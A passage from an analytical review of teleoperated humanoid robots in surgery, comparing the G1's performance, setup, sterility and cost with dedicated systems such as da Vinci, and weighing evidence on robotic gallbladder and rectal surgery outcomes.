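| Peg transfer, senior surgeons | 22.8 | 6.5 (Xi) |
| Peg transfer, junior surgeons | 63.8 | 12.2 (Xi) |

Senior surgeons using the humanoid moved pegs at the same pace as another group of surgeons moved rings on the dVRK. Even junior surgeons were faster on the Xi than that group was on the dVRK. The humanoid seems to have kept up with the dVRK partly because the dVRK is slow.

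The comparison is rough, because the objects differ and the paper does not give the seniority of the six surgeons who moved rings. The junior surgeons' 63.8 seconds also suggest that peg transfer was harder for some people on the humanoid. Peg transfer requires more varied wrist movements, which bring the robot's arms closer to their limits, and it takes longer, so delay and tracking errors have more chances to cause trouble. The tie in ring transfer came from a mostly novice group, with a scoring system that happened to favour the humanoid. To separate these explanations, the same people would have to do the same exercise on the humanoid, the dVRK and the Xi.

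The Xi is the more relevant comparison for a hospital because surgeons use that kind of machine on patients. The dVRK is useful mainly because researchers can reprogram it.

### Whether the humanoid beats surgery by hand

Liang and colleagues conclude that the humanoid outperformed manual operation in peg transfer, which is true for the instruments they tested. But surgeons learn this exercise with straight graspers, and in this study they had five minutes to get used to a wristed instrument. When they operated through the humanoid, software worked out how to move the instrument's handle.

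Using the same type of instrument in both conditions makes sense because any difference then comes from the robot and its software, not the tool. But the "manual" condition is no longer keyhole surgery as most surgeons practise it.

With straight instruments, people do peg transfer much faster. The American surgical society SAGES, in its *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014), sets trainees a target of 48 seconds without dropping anything out of view. This target is demanding. It is the average time of two experts, and complete novices needed an average of 57 attempts to meet the full training requirement. A more typical time is 84 seconds, the average that Cassera, Zheng and Swanstrom report in *Data Based Self Study Guidelines for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery Examination* for 1,048 exams that fifth-year surgical residents took in 2010.

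Students using a conventional keyhole set-up were faster than the San Diego surgeons were by hand. In *Learning curve of surgical novices using the single-port platform SymphonX*, the students averaged 299 seconds on their first attempt and 208 on their third. The senior surgeons in San Diego took 450 seconds by hand, and the junior ones took 1,234. The unfamiliar instruments, or something else about the set-up, must explain most of the surgeons' times, because surgeons are surely not four times slower than students at a standard keyhole exercise.

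A randomised trial with the same make of instrument suggests that unfamiliarity with the instruments slowed the surgeons. In *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*, Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues (2026) trained 53 medical students with either straight or wristed instruments, in three sessions with up to 30 minutes on each exercise. Afterwards, the median time for peg transfer was 83 seconds for students who had trained and tested with straight instruments, and 167 seconds for those who had trained and tested with wristed ones. Students who had trained with straight instruments and then switched to wristed ones took 413 seconds, close to the San Diego senior surgeons' 450.

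Their workload scores followed the same pattern. Students who switched to wristed instruments without training on them scored 131, compared with 56 for those trained on them and 42 for those using the straight instruments they knew. The very high workload the San Diego surgeons reported when working by hand may also reflect instruments they hadn't learned to use.

Other designs slow people down less. In *Evaluation of new motorized articulating laparoscopic instruments by laparoscopic novices*, 50 beginners took 4 minutes 50 seconds over a set of exercises with motorised instruments and 4 minutes 27 seconds with conventional ones. In *Laparoscopy training of novices with complex curved instruments using 2D- and 3D-visualization*, trained beginners did peg transfer in about 65 seconds with curved instruments and 50 with straight ones. These differences are far too small to explain a time of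 878 seconds, so the particular instrument and the lack of practice both seem to matter.

The humanoid looks slow against these figures. The senior surgeons took 273 seconds with it, more than three times the residents' exam average of 84 seconds and not much better than a student's first attempt with straight instruments. Medical students using wristed instruments by hand took 167 seconds after practising the exercise for at most an hour and a half. The studies used different boxes, cameras and rules, so small differences in times mean little, but the gap between 273 and 84 seconds is too large to explain that way. The results show that the G1 lets a surgeon control a wristed instrument better than an unpractised hand can, but not that it beats ordinary keyhole surgery, which it almost certainly doesn't on this exercise.

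Peg transfer may understate what robots in general can do. The senior surgeons' time of 78 seconds on the Xi was only slightly faster than the residents' average with straight graspers, and slower than the official target. A bending tip is barely needed to move objects around an open board, but it should help more with sewing or working at an awkward angle. When Bereuter and colleagues tested sewing, their trained students took 298 seconds with wristed instruments and 186 with straight ones, but these students were beginners working in a practice box. A more useful test for a humanoid would be a task that surgeons find difficult with straight instruments.

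The San Diego participants were also beginners on the humanoid, and their times would probably fall with practice. Students who had trained with the wristed instruments took less than half as long as those who had not. But practice would not lengthen the G1's arms or shorten its delay, so times on the humanoid might level off well above those on the Xi.

### Earlier experience with da Vinci

Some of the surgeons had presumably used da Vinci robots before, perhaps for years, but had five minutes on the humanoid, which would exaggerate the Xi's advantage. Liang and colleagues suggest that senior surgeons did better on every platform because they had more experience with both robotic and manual surgery, but they don't report how much robotic experience each participant had.

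Experience with da Vinci may also have improved surgeons' results with the humanoid, because its console works much like da Vinci's. That experience gave them no such advantage with the hand-held wristed instruments. The comparisons could therefore understate the humanoid's performance relative to the Xi and overstate it relative to the hand-held instruments.

Surgeons' familiarity with da Vinci probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the humanoid and dedicated robots. If it did, the gap should have been widest among senior surgeons, who had presumably used da Vinci most. But junior surgeons took about five times as long on the humanoid as on the da Vinci Xi, while senior surgeons took about three and a half times as long.

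According to UC San Diego, the researchers said that humanoids feel more natural to control, especially for people without training on specialised systems. The 12 novices in ring transfer are the clearest test of this, because they had no medical training and so almost certainly no habits from using da Vinci. They took almost twice as long on the humanoid as on the dVRK.

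## Standard instruments and ordinary operating rooms

A hospital might accept a slower robot if it worked with the hospital's existing instruments and rooms. Hospitals usually have to refit a room for a dedicated system, but UC San Diego describes the humanoid as fitting "seamlessly" into the operating room. The pig operations support this claim for some of the equipment, but the team had to build more than "seamlessly" suggests.

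### Instruments

The team used standard keyhole ports and standard equipment for inflating the abdomen. They also used a stereo camera, which Liang and colleagues describe as standard. Many keyhole cameras have only one lens, though, so some hospitals would have to buy a stereo camera or ask their surgeons to operate without a 3D view.

The robot used unmodified ArtiSential instruments, though each needed a custom mount. In *LapSurgie*, Liang and colleagues had already used one mount design for two kinds of grasper, so the team probably doesn't need a new design for every ArtiSential instrument.

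Most keyhole surgeons use straight instruments, and the staff who answered the survey after the pig operations asked for the robot to work with standard ones. That request is awkward for a robot whose main attraction is that it can use equipment hospitals already own. The lack of a clip applier, which meant people had to place the clips by hand, was part of the same compatibility problem.

Straight graspers usually have scissor-like handles, often with a catch that keeps the jaws shut and a wheel that turns the shaft. A clip applier needs a firm squeeze, and a suction tube has valves or buttons. A robot that holds instruments in a mount needs a way to work each of these controls, and its software needs each instrument's dimensions. Straight instruments would be easier to model because they have no bending joint between handle and shaft. But with them the robot would lose the wrist movements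 at the tip, which are one of its main advantages over ordinary keyhole surgery.

Changing instruments on the G1 was also slow, typically taking at least three minutes, whereas a surgeon working by hand can swap them in seconds.

### Floor space and setup

*Room Size Influences Flow in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kanji, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence on how much space a dedicated robot needs. Observers watched 56 da Vinci operations at two American hospitals, in eight rooms ranging from 386 to 691 square feet (36 to 64 square metres). They recorded every disruption caused by the physical surroundings, such as tight spaces, trailing cables or badly placed equipment.

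During docking, when staff have to clear a path for the robot, disruptions rose by 1.7 an hour for every 100 square feet less space. While staff were preparing the room and the patient, disruptions instead rose by 1.7 an hour for every extra 100 square feet. Room size made no significant difference once the surgeon was at the console, or over the operation as a whole.

These effects are modest. With a 15-minute docking phase, a room 100 square feet smaller would add less than half a disruption to each operation. The hospital mattered more. After adjusting for room size, one had 4.9 more disruptions an hour than the other during docking. Surgeons used da Vinci for hysterectomies and prostate removals in the smallest room, so it doesn't always need a large one. Kanji and colleagues observed only robotic operations, so their results can't show how many disruptions a smaller robot would avoid.

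It is also unclear how much such disruptions harm patients. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), a review covering seven studies of the subject, concluded that disruptions are frequent and make outcomes worse, and that docking and port placement are especially prone to delay. But *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes*, a study of 61 robotic prostate removals, found no significant link between disruptions and either complications or the length of the operation, though equipment problems did add to the staff's workload. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a small effect on complications.

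Setup time is easier to compare because several groups have timed docking. In *The use of laser-assisted cart positioning significantly reduces the docking time*, Baunacke, Hirtsiefer and colleagues (2025) timed da Vinci Xi and Hugo from the placement of the last port to the start of work at the console. Hugo is a dedicated surgical robot from Medtronic with four arms on separate carts. They also cite two direct comparisons by other groups. *Learning Curve of Docking Time in Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2026) gives figures for Hugo alone.

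| Docking time in minutes | da Vinci | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Baunacke and colleagues | 2.4 (5 operations) | 13.5 in the first 5 operations, 4.4 in the last 5 |
| Earlier comparison, 75 operations with each | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Earlier comparison, 50 operations with each | 6 | 11 |
| *Learning Curve of Docking Time* | not tested | 5 (median of 68 operations) |

The groups may not have started and stopped the clock at the same points. *A simple technique to improve docking time in robotic surgery* (2024) cites published times from 4 minutes, not counting instrument insertion, to 29 minutes, measured from the first cut until all the instruments are in. Docking is a small part of most operations. In the series of 68, it took less than 3% of the operating time.

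Liang and colleagues don't report how long the G1 took to set up, but they redeployed it repeatedly. Each redeployment typically took about as long as experienced staff in Baunacke and colleagues' study needed to dock a da Vinci, or longer, and staff normally dock a da Vinci only once. The pig operations therefore provide no evidence that a humanoid saves setup time. However, it is harsh to compare a first attempt with the work of experienced staff, and the Hugo team cut its docking time by two-thirds in less than a year.

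The G1 probably takes up less floor than da Vinci. Nikita Thareja, a surgical resident and co-author, told UC San Diego that the team was surprised by how well the robot "meshed with our workspace and workflow". But nobody has published the floor area of the whole setup, which also includes a console, camera equipment, a gas supply and a bedside assistant. *Robotic-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2026) makes a similar point about joint-replacement robots, which come with navigation, imaging and display equipment.

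The operating rooms in the pig study were already equipped for robotic surgery, so the team did not test the G1 in a cramped or ordinary one. The G1's clearest advantage may be its weight, which is less than a twentieth of a dedicated system's. It would be much easier to move between rooms or load into a vehicle.

### Reaching across the patient

The G1's small body saves space, but its short arms offset some of that saving because the robot has to stand very close to the ports. An operating table is about 50 cm wide. If the robot's shoulder is 10 cm back from the edge, a port in the middle of the abdomen is 35 cm away horizontally, within reach of a 45 cm arm. A port 15 cm farther across is 50 cm away and out of reach.

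Tilting the instrument can increase how far the robot has to reach. Because the shaft pivots at the port, the robot has to push the handle away from itself to bring the tip towards its side of the table. With 20 cm of shaft outside the body, leaning the instrument 30 degrees away from the robot moves the handle 10 cm farther away. For the port in the middle of the abdomen, the robot then has to reach about 45 cm horizontally, which leaves its arm almost straight and with little freedom to turn the instrument.

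Moving the robot closer doesn't solve the problem, because its arms have less room to move when a port is near its chest. At 1.32 m tall, the robot may also have to reach up to the instrument handles, which stand well above the inflated abdomen. Staff could lower the table, but the bedside assistant would then have to stoop.

A human surgeon gets around such limits by leaning over the patient, stepping sideways or briefly reaching into a colleague's space. Liang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid's small size could leave assistants more room for suction, retraction and changing instruments, and could help everyone see the patient. That may be true of a robot at the side of the table, but it is less likely if short arms force the robot to stand where the assistant otherwise would. The paper includes no measurements of crowding, and the bedside assistants rated the job as only moderately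 comfortable.

### Keeping the robot sterile

In the pig operations, the team put gloves over the robot's arms to keep them sterile. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of what surgery on people requires. Hospitals sterilise most reusable surgical instruments in an autoclave, a chamber that kills microbes with pressurised steam. Current commercial humanoids have no parts that can be autoclaved, and the heat and moisture would ruin ordinary motors, batteries and circuit boards.

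Dedicated robots have the same problem, and their makers have largely solved it. Da Vinci arms don't go in an autoclave either, so staff cover each one with a sterile drape to keep the patient side sterile. A connector built into the drape transmits the motors' movements to a sterile instrument on that side.

A humanoid could use a similar barrier. The instrument and its mount would be sterile and would clip onto the robot's wrist through a connector in the drape. The servo that opens the jaws is harder to deal with because it sits beside the instrument's handle. Engineers would have to seal it well enough to sterilise it or put it behind the drape. Either way, the hospital would need another part made specially for this robot.

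Covering the rest of the robot may affect how well it works. The head camera has to see the markers that show where the ports are, and a drape in front of it could blur or distort the picture. Even a slight distortion would matter, since small errors in locating a port grow larger at the instrument's tip. Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes, but warn that the covering must not interfere with the sensors or the calibration of the robot's movements. A drape could also trap heat around motors that occasionally overheated with only gloves over the arms. The team has not yet reported trying a full set of drapes.

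### Holding the camera in sinus surgery

In the Johns Hopkins cadaver experiment, reported in February 2026, Cho and colleagues tested a G1 in a tighter space than the abdomen. A surgeon with more than 15 years' experience of sinus surgery performed a sphenoidectomy, an operation on an air-filled cavity deep behind the nose. The surgeon's instruments and the endoscope share a narrow passage through the nostril, so the assistant has to show the tissue clearly without getting in the way.

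The team fixed the robot to a chair so that its legs and trunk could not move. They attached a standard rigid endoscope to its right arm with a 3D-printed adapter. A trained researcher controlled the arm with a headset and hand-held controllers, and talked to the surgeon throughout. The researcher guided the endoscope to the sinus, held it still while the surgeon removed tissue, and then moved it to show the newly exposed area.

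The surgeon completed the operation, and the view did not drift or shake. The surgeon found the robot better than expected but "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant. One complaint was that the robot sometimes pressed on the surrounding tissue hard enough to show in the picture, and this pressure could have injured a living patient. The operator could not feel the pressure, and Cho and colleagues can't tell whether the robot, the controls or inexperience caused it.

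The robot also got in the way of the surgeon's instruments because it held the endoscope in the centre of the passage. An assistant normally holds it against the edge, leaving the middle free. Cho and colleagues think a different position, mount or angle of approach would help, though they accept that a humanoid may never adjust its posture as freely as a person.

This was one operation with one surgeon, and the team assessed it mainly through an interview of about 30 minutes. They reported no measurements of force or of how steady the endoscope was, and no human assistant or robotic camera holder did the same job for comparison. The steady view is believable because robot arms are good at holding still. Existing camera holders such as SoloAssist and FreeHand offer the same benefit without a humanoid.

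Cho and colleagues conclude that the humanoid form can meet the physical demands of assisting in surgery. But the robot used very little of that form, because its legs and trunk were immobilised and the endoscope was bolted to one arm. The result is therefore better evidence about the G1's right arm than about the humanoid form.

### Human-shaped hands on mannequins

The San Diego engineers had already tested a G1's hands more fully. In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) fitted the robot with commercial five-fingered hands and had it try seven medical tasks on mannequins and other models. None of its operators was a clinician. Cameras and trackers followed the operator's hands, and software adjusted the arms' movements in response to the forces on them, to keep the robot from pressing too hard.

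| Task | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to the chest with a stethoscope | About 6 seconds to move to each new spot | The robot's vibrations masked some of the sound |
| Feeling the position of a fetus | Completed the usual sequence of presses | The hands gave poor pressure readings |
| Squeezing a bag to push air through a face mask | 87% of breaths had the right volume with one hand, 93% with two | Holding the mask tightly against the face |
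| Putting a breathing tube through the mouth | Succeeded after a person helped to lift the jaw | Too little force |
| Cutting an opening in the windpipe | 3 of 10 cuts succeeded, 4 were too short, 3 damaged other tissue | Too little force and no sense of touch |
| Injection guided by ultrasound | 14 of 20 reached the target | Needle missing from the ultrasound picture |
| Passing a needle and thread through a pad | 7 of 16 succeeded | The needle turned as it entered the pad |

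The robot did best at squeezing the bag. It delivered a breath every 6 seconds, within the recommended 5 to 6 seconds, while three people who tried the same task squeezed slightly too often. The percentages for volume are less impressive because they come from only 15 breaths, so the difference between 87% and 93% is a single breath. When the robot used both hands, a person had to hold the mask. Regular squeezing is easy to automate, and hospitals already have ventilators that do it.

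Atar and colleagues compare the robot's 70% success rate for injections with 36% for untrained medical students and 90% for experienced anaesthetists, both from other studies. The students, like the robot, practised on a model, but the anaesthetists were finding difficult veins in children. That is surely harder than hitting a vessel in a block of artificial tissue, so the robot would probably trail the anaesthetists by more than 20 percentage points on the same task.

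Strength was a clear limit. Atar and colleagues cite an estimate that lifting the jaw and tongue to place a breathing tube takes 44 newtons, the weight of about 4.5 kg, which is more than even the stronger version of the G1 can carry. A larger humanoid could be strong enough, but size would not fix the trouble with the suturing needle, which came from poor visibility and a lack of touch.

These experiments are still the best evidence that human-shaped hands are useful. The same pair of hands held a stethoscope, a scalpel, a syringe, an ultrasound probe and a surgical clamp, and no ordinary robot gripper would hold all of these well. Hand tracking was too unreliable for precise work, so software matched the operator's hand to the nearest of several stored grasps instead of copying its movements freely. When the San Diego group moved to keyhole instruments later that year, it used a mount and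 a servo instead of the fingers' grip. Keyhole work probably needs a firmer hold, and the control software needs the exact position of the handle.

### Two arms on a cart

In the pig operations, the G1 stood in one place and moved the instruments with its arms. Its legs did not help with the surgery and may have made it harder, since the base drifted. Its fingers also did little because mounts held the instruments. The head camera was useful for finding the ports, but a camera on a pole could do the same. A fair test of whether the human shape helps would therefore compare the humanoid with two general-purpose robot arms on a heavy cart.

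Liang and colleagues acknowledge that other engineers have used general-purpose arms for keyhole surgery, with software to hold the pivot. They object that those systems still needed instruments made for robots, whereas a humanoid can use instruments made for people. The earlier systems did have this limitation, but it has little to do with their shape. The San Diego team's mount and its method of calculating the handle's position should also work on an industrial arm with enough joints. Rodriguez and colleagues have already shown in live pigs that such an arm can hold a software pivot closely, though their instrument was fixed rigidly to the arm.

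A cart would not sway or fall over, it could run on mains power, and its builders could choose arms long and strong enough for the job. A surgeon working from the same console would probably notice no other difference. If a humanoid does feel more natural to control, as UC San Diego's researchers think, this is more likely due to the controls than to the robot's resemblance to a person.

Carts also have drawbacks. Teams can operate with arms on carts, as they do with Hugo, but positioning the carts takes practice. Baunacke and colleagues attached a laser to each cart and lined it up with marks on the ceiling. This cut docking time from 10.4 to 5.4 minutes for nurses new to the system and made no difference for experienced ones. Two industrial arms with a stable base would also weigh much more than a G1. A humanoid would be easier to carry to a remote clinic, and mass production might make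 it cheaper.

Nobody appears to have directly compared the G1 with two arms on a cart. Surgeons could do this fairly simply by performing peg transfer with each, using the same console, mounts and instruments. If the cart did better, a hospital would need some reason other than surgery to choose the humanoid.

### Fetching, setting up and cleaning

UC San Diego suggests that one advantage of a humanoid is that it could fetch tools during an operation and clean the room afterwards. A pair of arms on a cart would stand idle between operations.

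The researchers have not yet tested that advantage. The pig study did not include fetching or cleaning, the mannequin tasks involved no walking, and the Johns Hopkins robot was attached to a chair. Kernbach and colleagues, who would start humanoids on support jobs such as fetching and cleaning, have published a plan for testing them rather than a trial. According to humanoid.guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles*, they value the human form because it could let a robot use drawers, touchscreens and existing equipment without major rebuilding. They also list hazards, including loss of balance, spilled fluids and electromagnetic interference, and leave open whether a humanoid is the right form for an operating room.

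Commercial interest is also at an early stage. The robotics company PeritasAI and the American hospital group AdventHealth have agreed to explore using humanoids to support surgical teams, according to *The humanoid robots are coming … to the perioperative suite?* (Paone, 2026). The partners have not announced any results. They describe the robots as purpose-built for clinical settings, so these may not be the cheap, general-purpose machines that Yip has in mind.

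Non-humanoid robots are further along. *The Robotic Circulating Nurse*, by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and three companies, describes a mobile robot that works autonomously in the non-sterile parts of an operating room. Its developers present it as a service robot, not a humanoid.

The case for hands is stronger than the case for legs. Opening drawers, tearing open packets and pressing buttons all require something like fingers, but a robot on wheels can have those too. Hospitals have flat floors and lifts because staff move beds and heavy equipment. Legs would be more useful on stairs or rough ground, as in the battlefield and disaster settings that Liu and Yip describe. Cables on the floor are a hazard for both legged and wheeled robots, and Kanji and colleagues attributed almost a fifth of the disruptions they recorded to wires and cords.

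Using one robot for all these jobs would also bring back the sterility problem. A humanoid that left the sterile area around the table to collect something would need new drapes, and probably a fresh calibration, before it could hold an instrument again. A hospital could avoid this by giving the robot only one role during each operation and leaving the cleaning until afterwards, but it would then need a second robot or a person to fetch things.

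## Patient results, cost and access

Nobody appears to have operated on a living person through a humanoid, so the record of dedicated robots is the best guide to what patients might gain. For gallbladder removal, that record is weaker than da Vinci's popularity suggests. Several large American studies found more bile duct injuries with robots than with ordinary keyhole surgery, another found no significant difference, and two recent ones found fewer.

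### Bile duct injuries with dedicated robots

*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) compared 25,084 robotic gallbladder removals with just over a million ordinary keyhole ones, all done between 2010 and 2019 on patients covered by Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people. The main outcome was severe injury, meaning one that a surgeon had to repair within a year by joining a bile duct to the intestine. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, Kalata and colleagues found a rate of 0.7% with robots and 0.2% without, or about one extra severe injury in every 200 operations. Overall complication rates were almost the same, at about 20.5%.

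Surgeons might use robots for the hardest cases, or for the easiest while they are learning, so their choice of patients could bias the comparison either way. To reduce this bias, Kalata and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects a patient's chance of having a robotic operation but should not otherwise affect the result. They chose the share of gallbladder removals that surgeons in the patient's region had done with robots the year before. A patient in a region where surgeons often use robots is more likely to have a robotic operation, however inflamed the gallbladder is.

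With this method, the rates were 0.4% with robots and 0.2% without, or about one extra injury per 500 operations. The risk was still 1.88 times as high with robots (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.63), but the gap was less than half its original size. The results could be biased, because regions that buy robots early may differ in other ways, such as how readily their surgeons operate.

The study also left out patients who went home the same day. An injury tends to keep a patient in hospital, so operations with injuries were more likely to enter the data than uneventful ones. This would inflate the injury rates for both methods, but probably more for robots, because 34% of the robotic operations were planned, compared with 15% of the others. The results suggest this happened, since planned operations had higher injury rates than urgent ones, both with robots (1.3% against 0.3%) and without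 (0.5% against 0.2%), although urgent operations usually involve more inflamed tissue. But robotic operations also had a higher injury rate among urgent cases, so the missing patients probably don't explain the whole difference.

Dickens criticised the study in *Common Bile Duct Injury in Cholecystectomy* (2024), a letter to the journal. Kalata and colleagues replied that they were glad their study had prompted discussion of the robot's role.

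In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) tested the common argument that robotic surgery has worse results because surgeons save robots for difficult patients. They divided Medicare patients into three groups by predicted risk of complications. In the low-risk group, 0.47% had a severe bile duct injury after robotic surgery and 0.15% after ordinary keyhole surgery. In the high-risk group, the rates were 1.03% and 0.33%. The injury rate was therefore higher for low-risk patients who had robotic surgery than for high-risk patients who had keyhole surgery.

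This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because four of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study and most of the years overlap. The relative risks in the three groups are almost identical, at 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11. The published rate implies only about 80 injuries among the patients who had robotic surgery in this analysis, so the ratios should have varied more by chance. They probably come from a statistical model that applied one multiplier to all patients, in which case the three groups aren't separate tests.

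Inexperience probably caused at least some of the injuries. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, another analysis of operations from 2010 to 2019, estimated that a surgeon would need to do 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. It is plausible that injuries fall with experience, but the estimate is shaky. Of the surgeons in the data, 87% had done fewer than ten robotic operations, and the published totals average between three and four per surgeon, so the estimate must depend on very few surgeons or on extrapolation. Surgeons would also have operated on patients who weren't in the data, so the totals understate their experience.

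### Later studies and why they disagree

A 2025 study of privately insured adults with acute gallbladder disease found no significant difference in bile duct injuries between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery. Researchers matched 35,037 robotic operations with the same number of keyhole ones, and 0.37% of the robotic patients had a bile duct injury, according to Medical Dialogues' *Robotic vs. Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. But the robotic patients had more complications, longer stays and more surgical drains, according to OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025).

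The evidence most favourable to surgical robots comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its researchers reviewed 23,513 gallbladder removals from 2014 to 2025, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026). They adjusted for the surgeon's experience and the severity of any acute inflammation, neither of which the Medicare claims record directly. Bile duct injuries followed 0.65% of robotic operations and 1.02% of non-robotic operations. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.72 percentage points in the robots' favour, so the true benefit could be negligible.

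Researchers in Texas also found fewer bile duct injuries with robots, but their study recorded only 20 injuries in 32,740 operations. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) advises surgeons to treat the result as a hypothesis.

| Source | Patients | Injured, robotic | Injured, ordinary keyhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalata and colleagues, main analysis | Medicare, 2010–2019 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
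| Kalata and colleagues, instrumental variable | Medicare, 2010–2019 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mullens and colleagues | Medicare, 2010–2021 | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Medical Dialogues | Private insurance, 2016–2021 | 0.37% | No significant difference |
| American College of Surgeons | Mayo Clinic, 2014–2025 | 0.65% | 1.02% |
| STITCHES | Texas inpatients, 2024 | 0.027% | 0.079% |

The rates are comparable only within a row. The Medicare studies counted only injuries that needed a major repair, whereas the Texas study counted only those that staff recognised before the patient left hospital. The Mayo Clinic's rate for ordinary keyhole surgery is about five times Medicare's, most likely because its researchers included smaller injuries. A robot could plausibly reduce small leaks without preventing the misreadings of anatomy that lead to the worst injuries.

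Surgeons' experience may explain much of the disagreement. Robots look worst in national data, which include many beginners, and best in a hospital group whose researchers adjusted for the surgeon's experience. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a research review (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also cites large series by experienced teams with major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. But hospitals with excellent results are also the most likely to publish them.

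The problem has not clearly gone away as robots have become common. Feedbagel's *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury* summarises a study of 379,970 Medicare patients that again found more than double the risk of severe injury with robots. Over the same period, the share of these operations done with robots rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023. That growth must have brought in many new users, so inexperience could explain the result, but so could a lasting disadvantage of robotic surgery. In a white paper, SAGES (2025) called the evidence mixed and asked for structured training and tests of competence.

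A randomised trial would avoid the bias in how surgeons choose patients, but detecting a difference between 0.4% and 0.2% with 80% power would take about 23,000 patients. A team introducing a humanoid would face the same difficulty, and its surgeons would also have to learn to use a new machine that is slower and less accurate than da Vinci.

Robots have a clearer advantage in avoiding conversion to open surgery. Mukadam and colleagues report that in large national databases, the odds of conversion were about half as high with robots. Open surgery requires a larger cut, which hurts more and takes longer to heal. The researchers otherwise found recovery, readmission and quality of life to be generally similar. They concluded that robots should not routinely replace ordinary keyhole surgery for uncomplicated gallbladder disease, though robots may help in difficult cases.

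*Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) describes a study that supports this view. Among surgeons proficient in both methods, robots led to fewer conversions and serious complications, mostly in technically difficult operations and heavier patients, while leaner patients with easier operations did not benefit.

### Operations in which robots help more

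The case for robots is stronger in rectal cancer surgery. The surgeon must work deep in the pelvis, where bone leaves little room for straight instruments, and remove the tumour without damaging nearby nerves. In the REAL trial, researchers at 11 Chinese centres randomly assigned 1,240 patients to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. After three years, the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the other group, according to ESCP's *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026). That is one fewer recurrence for every 42 patients. The robotic group also had better bladder and sexual function in the months after surgery, but overall survival did not differ significantly.

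An earlier international trial of 471 patients, ROLARR, was less encouraging. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of non-robotic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The robotic operations took 51 minutes longer and cost about $1,100 more. REAL is larger and followed patients for longer, so it deserves more weight on cancer recurrence, but its result comes from one country and needs repeating.

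Robots can also make keyhole surgery practical where surgeons would otherwise make a large cut. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of four randomised trials of a major pancreas operation, with 745 patients. Major complications were about as common with robots as with open surgery (34% against 32%), but patients who had robotic surgery recovered about two days sooner. For cancer of the womb lining, *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer* found fewer switches to open surgery with robots than with ordinary keyhole surgery in randomised trials, and generally higher direct costs. For groin hernia, Geropoulos and colleagues cite a trial of 102 patients that found no difference in pain, quality of life or recurrence after two years.

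Robots seem to help most in deep, cramped or scarred parts of the body. Operating there demands reach, strength and fine control of the instrument tip, and the G1 humanoid is weak in all three. Gallbladder removal suits its short arms better, but patients benefit least from a robot when that operation is routine.

### What the purchase price leaves out

Liu told UC San Diego that the humanoid was "a fraction of the cost" of a dedicated system. That is certainly true of the robot alone. A new da Vinci costs millions of dollars, whereas the basic G1 starts at $16,000. But a hospital would need the programmable EDU version, for which Unitree asks buyers to request a quote, and a good deal of other equipment and help:

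- a console with da Vinci-type hand controllers
- a stereo camera and the equipment that runs it
- wristed instruments and their mounts
- sterile covers
- engineers to position and recalibrate the robot, and a surgeon or fellow at the bedside
- repairs, spare parts and a replacement robot if one fails during an operation
- approval, insurance and training

Liang and colleagues hope that a cheaper humanoid would spread robotic surgery beyond rich hospitals, which currently pay for proprietary supplies and maintenance contracts as well as the machine. They may be underestimating how much of these extra costs would remain with a humanoid. A company that sold one for surgery would have to support it around the clock, and the wristed instruments used in the pig operations were also commercial products from a single maker.

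Instruments are a large part of the cost of an operation. In a study of more than 14,000 gallbladder removals, disposable instruments had a median cost of $1,309 with a robot and $534 without, according to Mukadam and colleagues. The most economical keyhole surgeons spent an average of $272. Mukadam and colleagues also cite an estimate of $1,038 per operation for the robot and $663 for its service contract. The estimate comes from a study of single-site surgery, in which all the instruments go through one cut, but owning the robot should cost about the same when surgeons make several cuts.

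The ownership figures are plausible. At 250 operations a year, close to the average for da Vinci systems in 2025, $1,038 per operation would pay for a $2 million machine in just under eight years. The service cost would total about $166,000 a year.

Whole hospital bills show the same pattern, though the size of the gap depends on what the hospital counts. Mukadam and colleagues cite a European hospital where a planned gallbladder removal cost €2,088 with a robot and €1,726 without. Kalata and colleagues cite an American one where the figures were $8,870 and $5,771. But Mukadam and colleagues also report one analysis of emergency operations in which total hospital costs did not differ after adjustment. epocrates' *Robotic surgery may pay off in complex gallbladder cases* (2026) describes a study of 863 patients at a specialist centre, which suggests that robots may save money later by sparing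 patients with complex disease further bile duct procedures.

### A worked example

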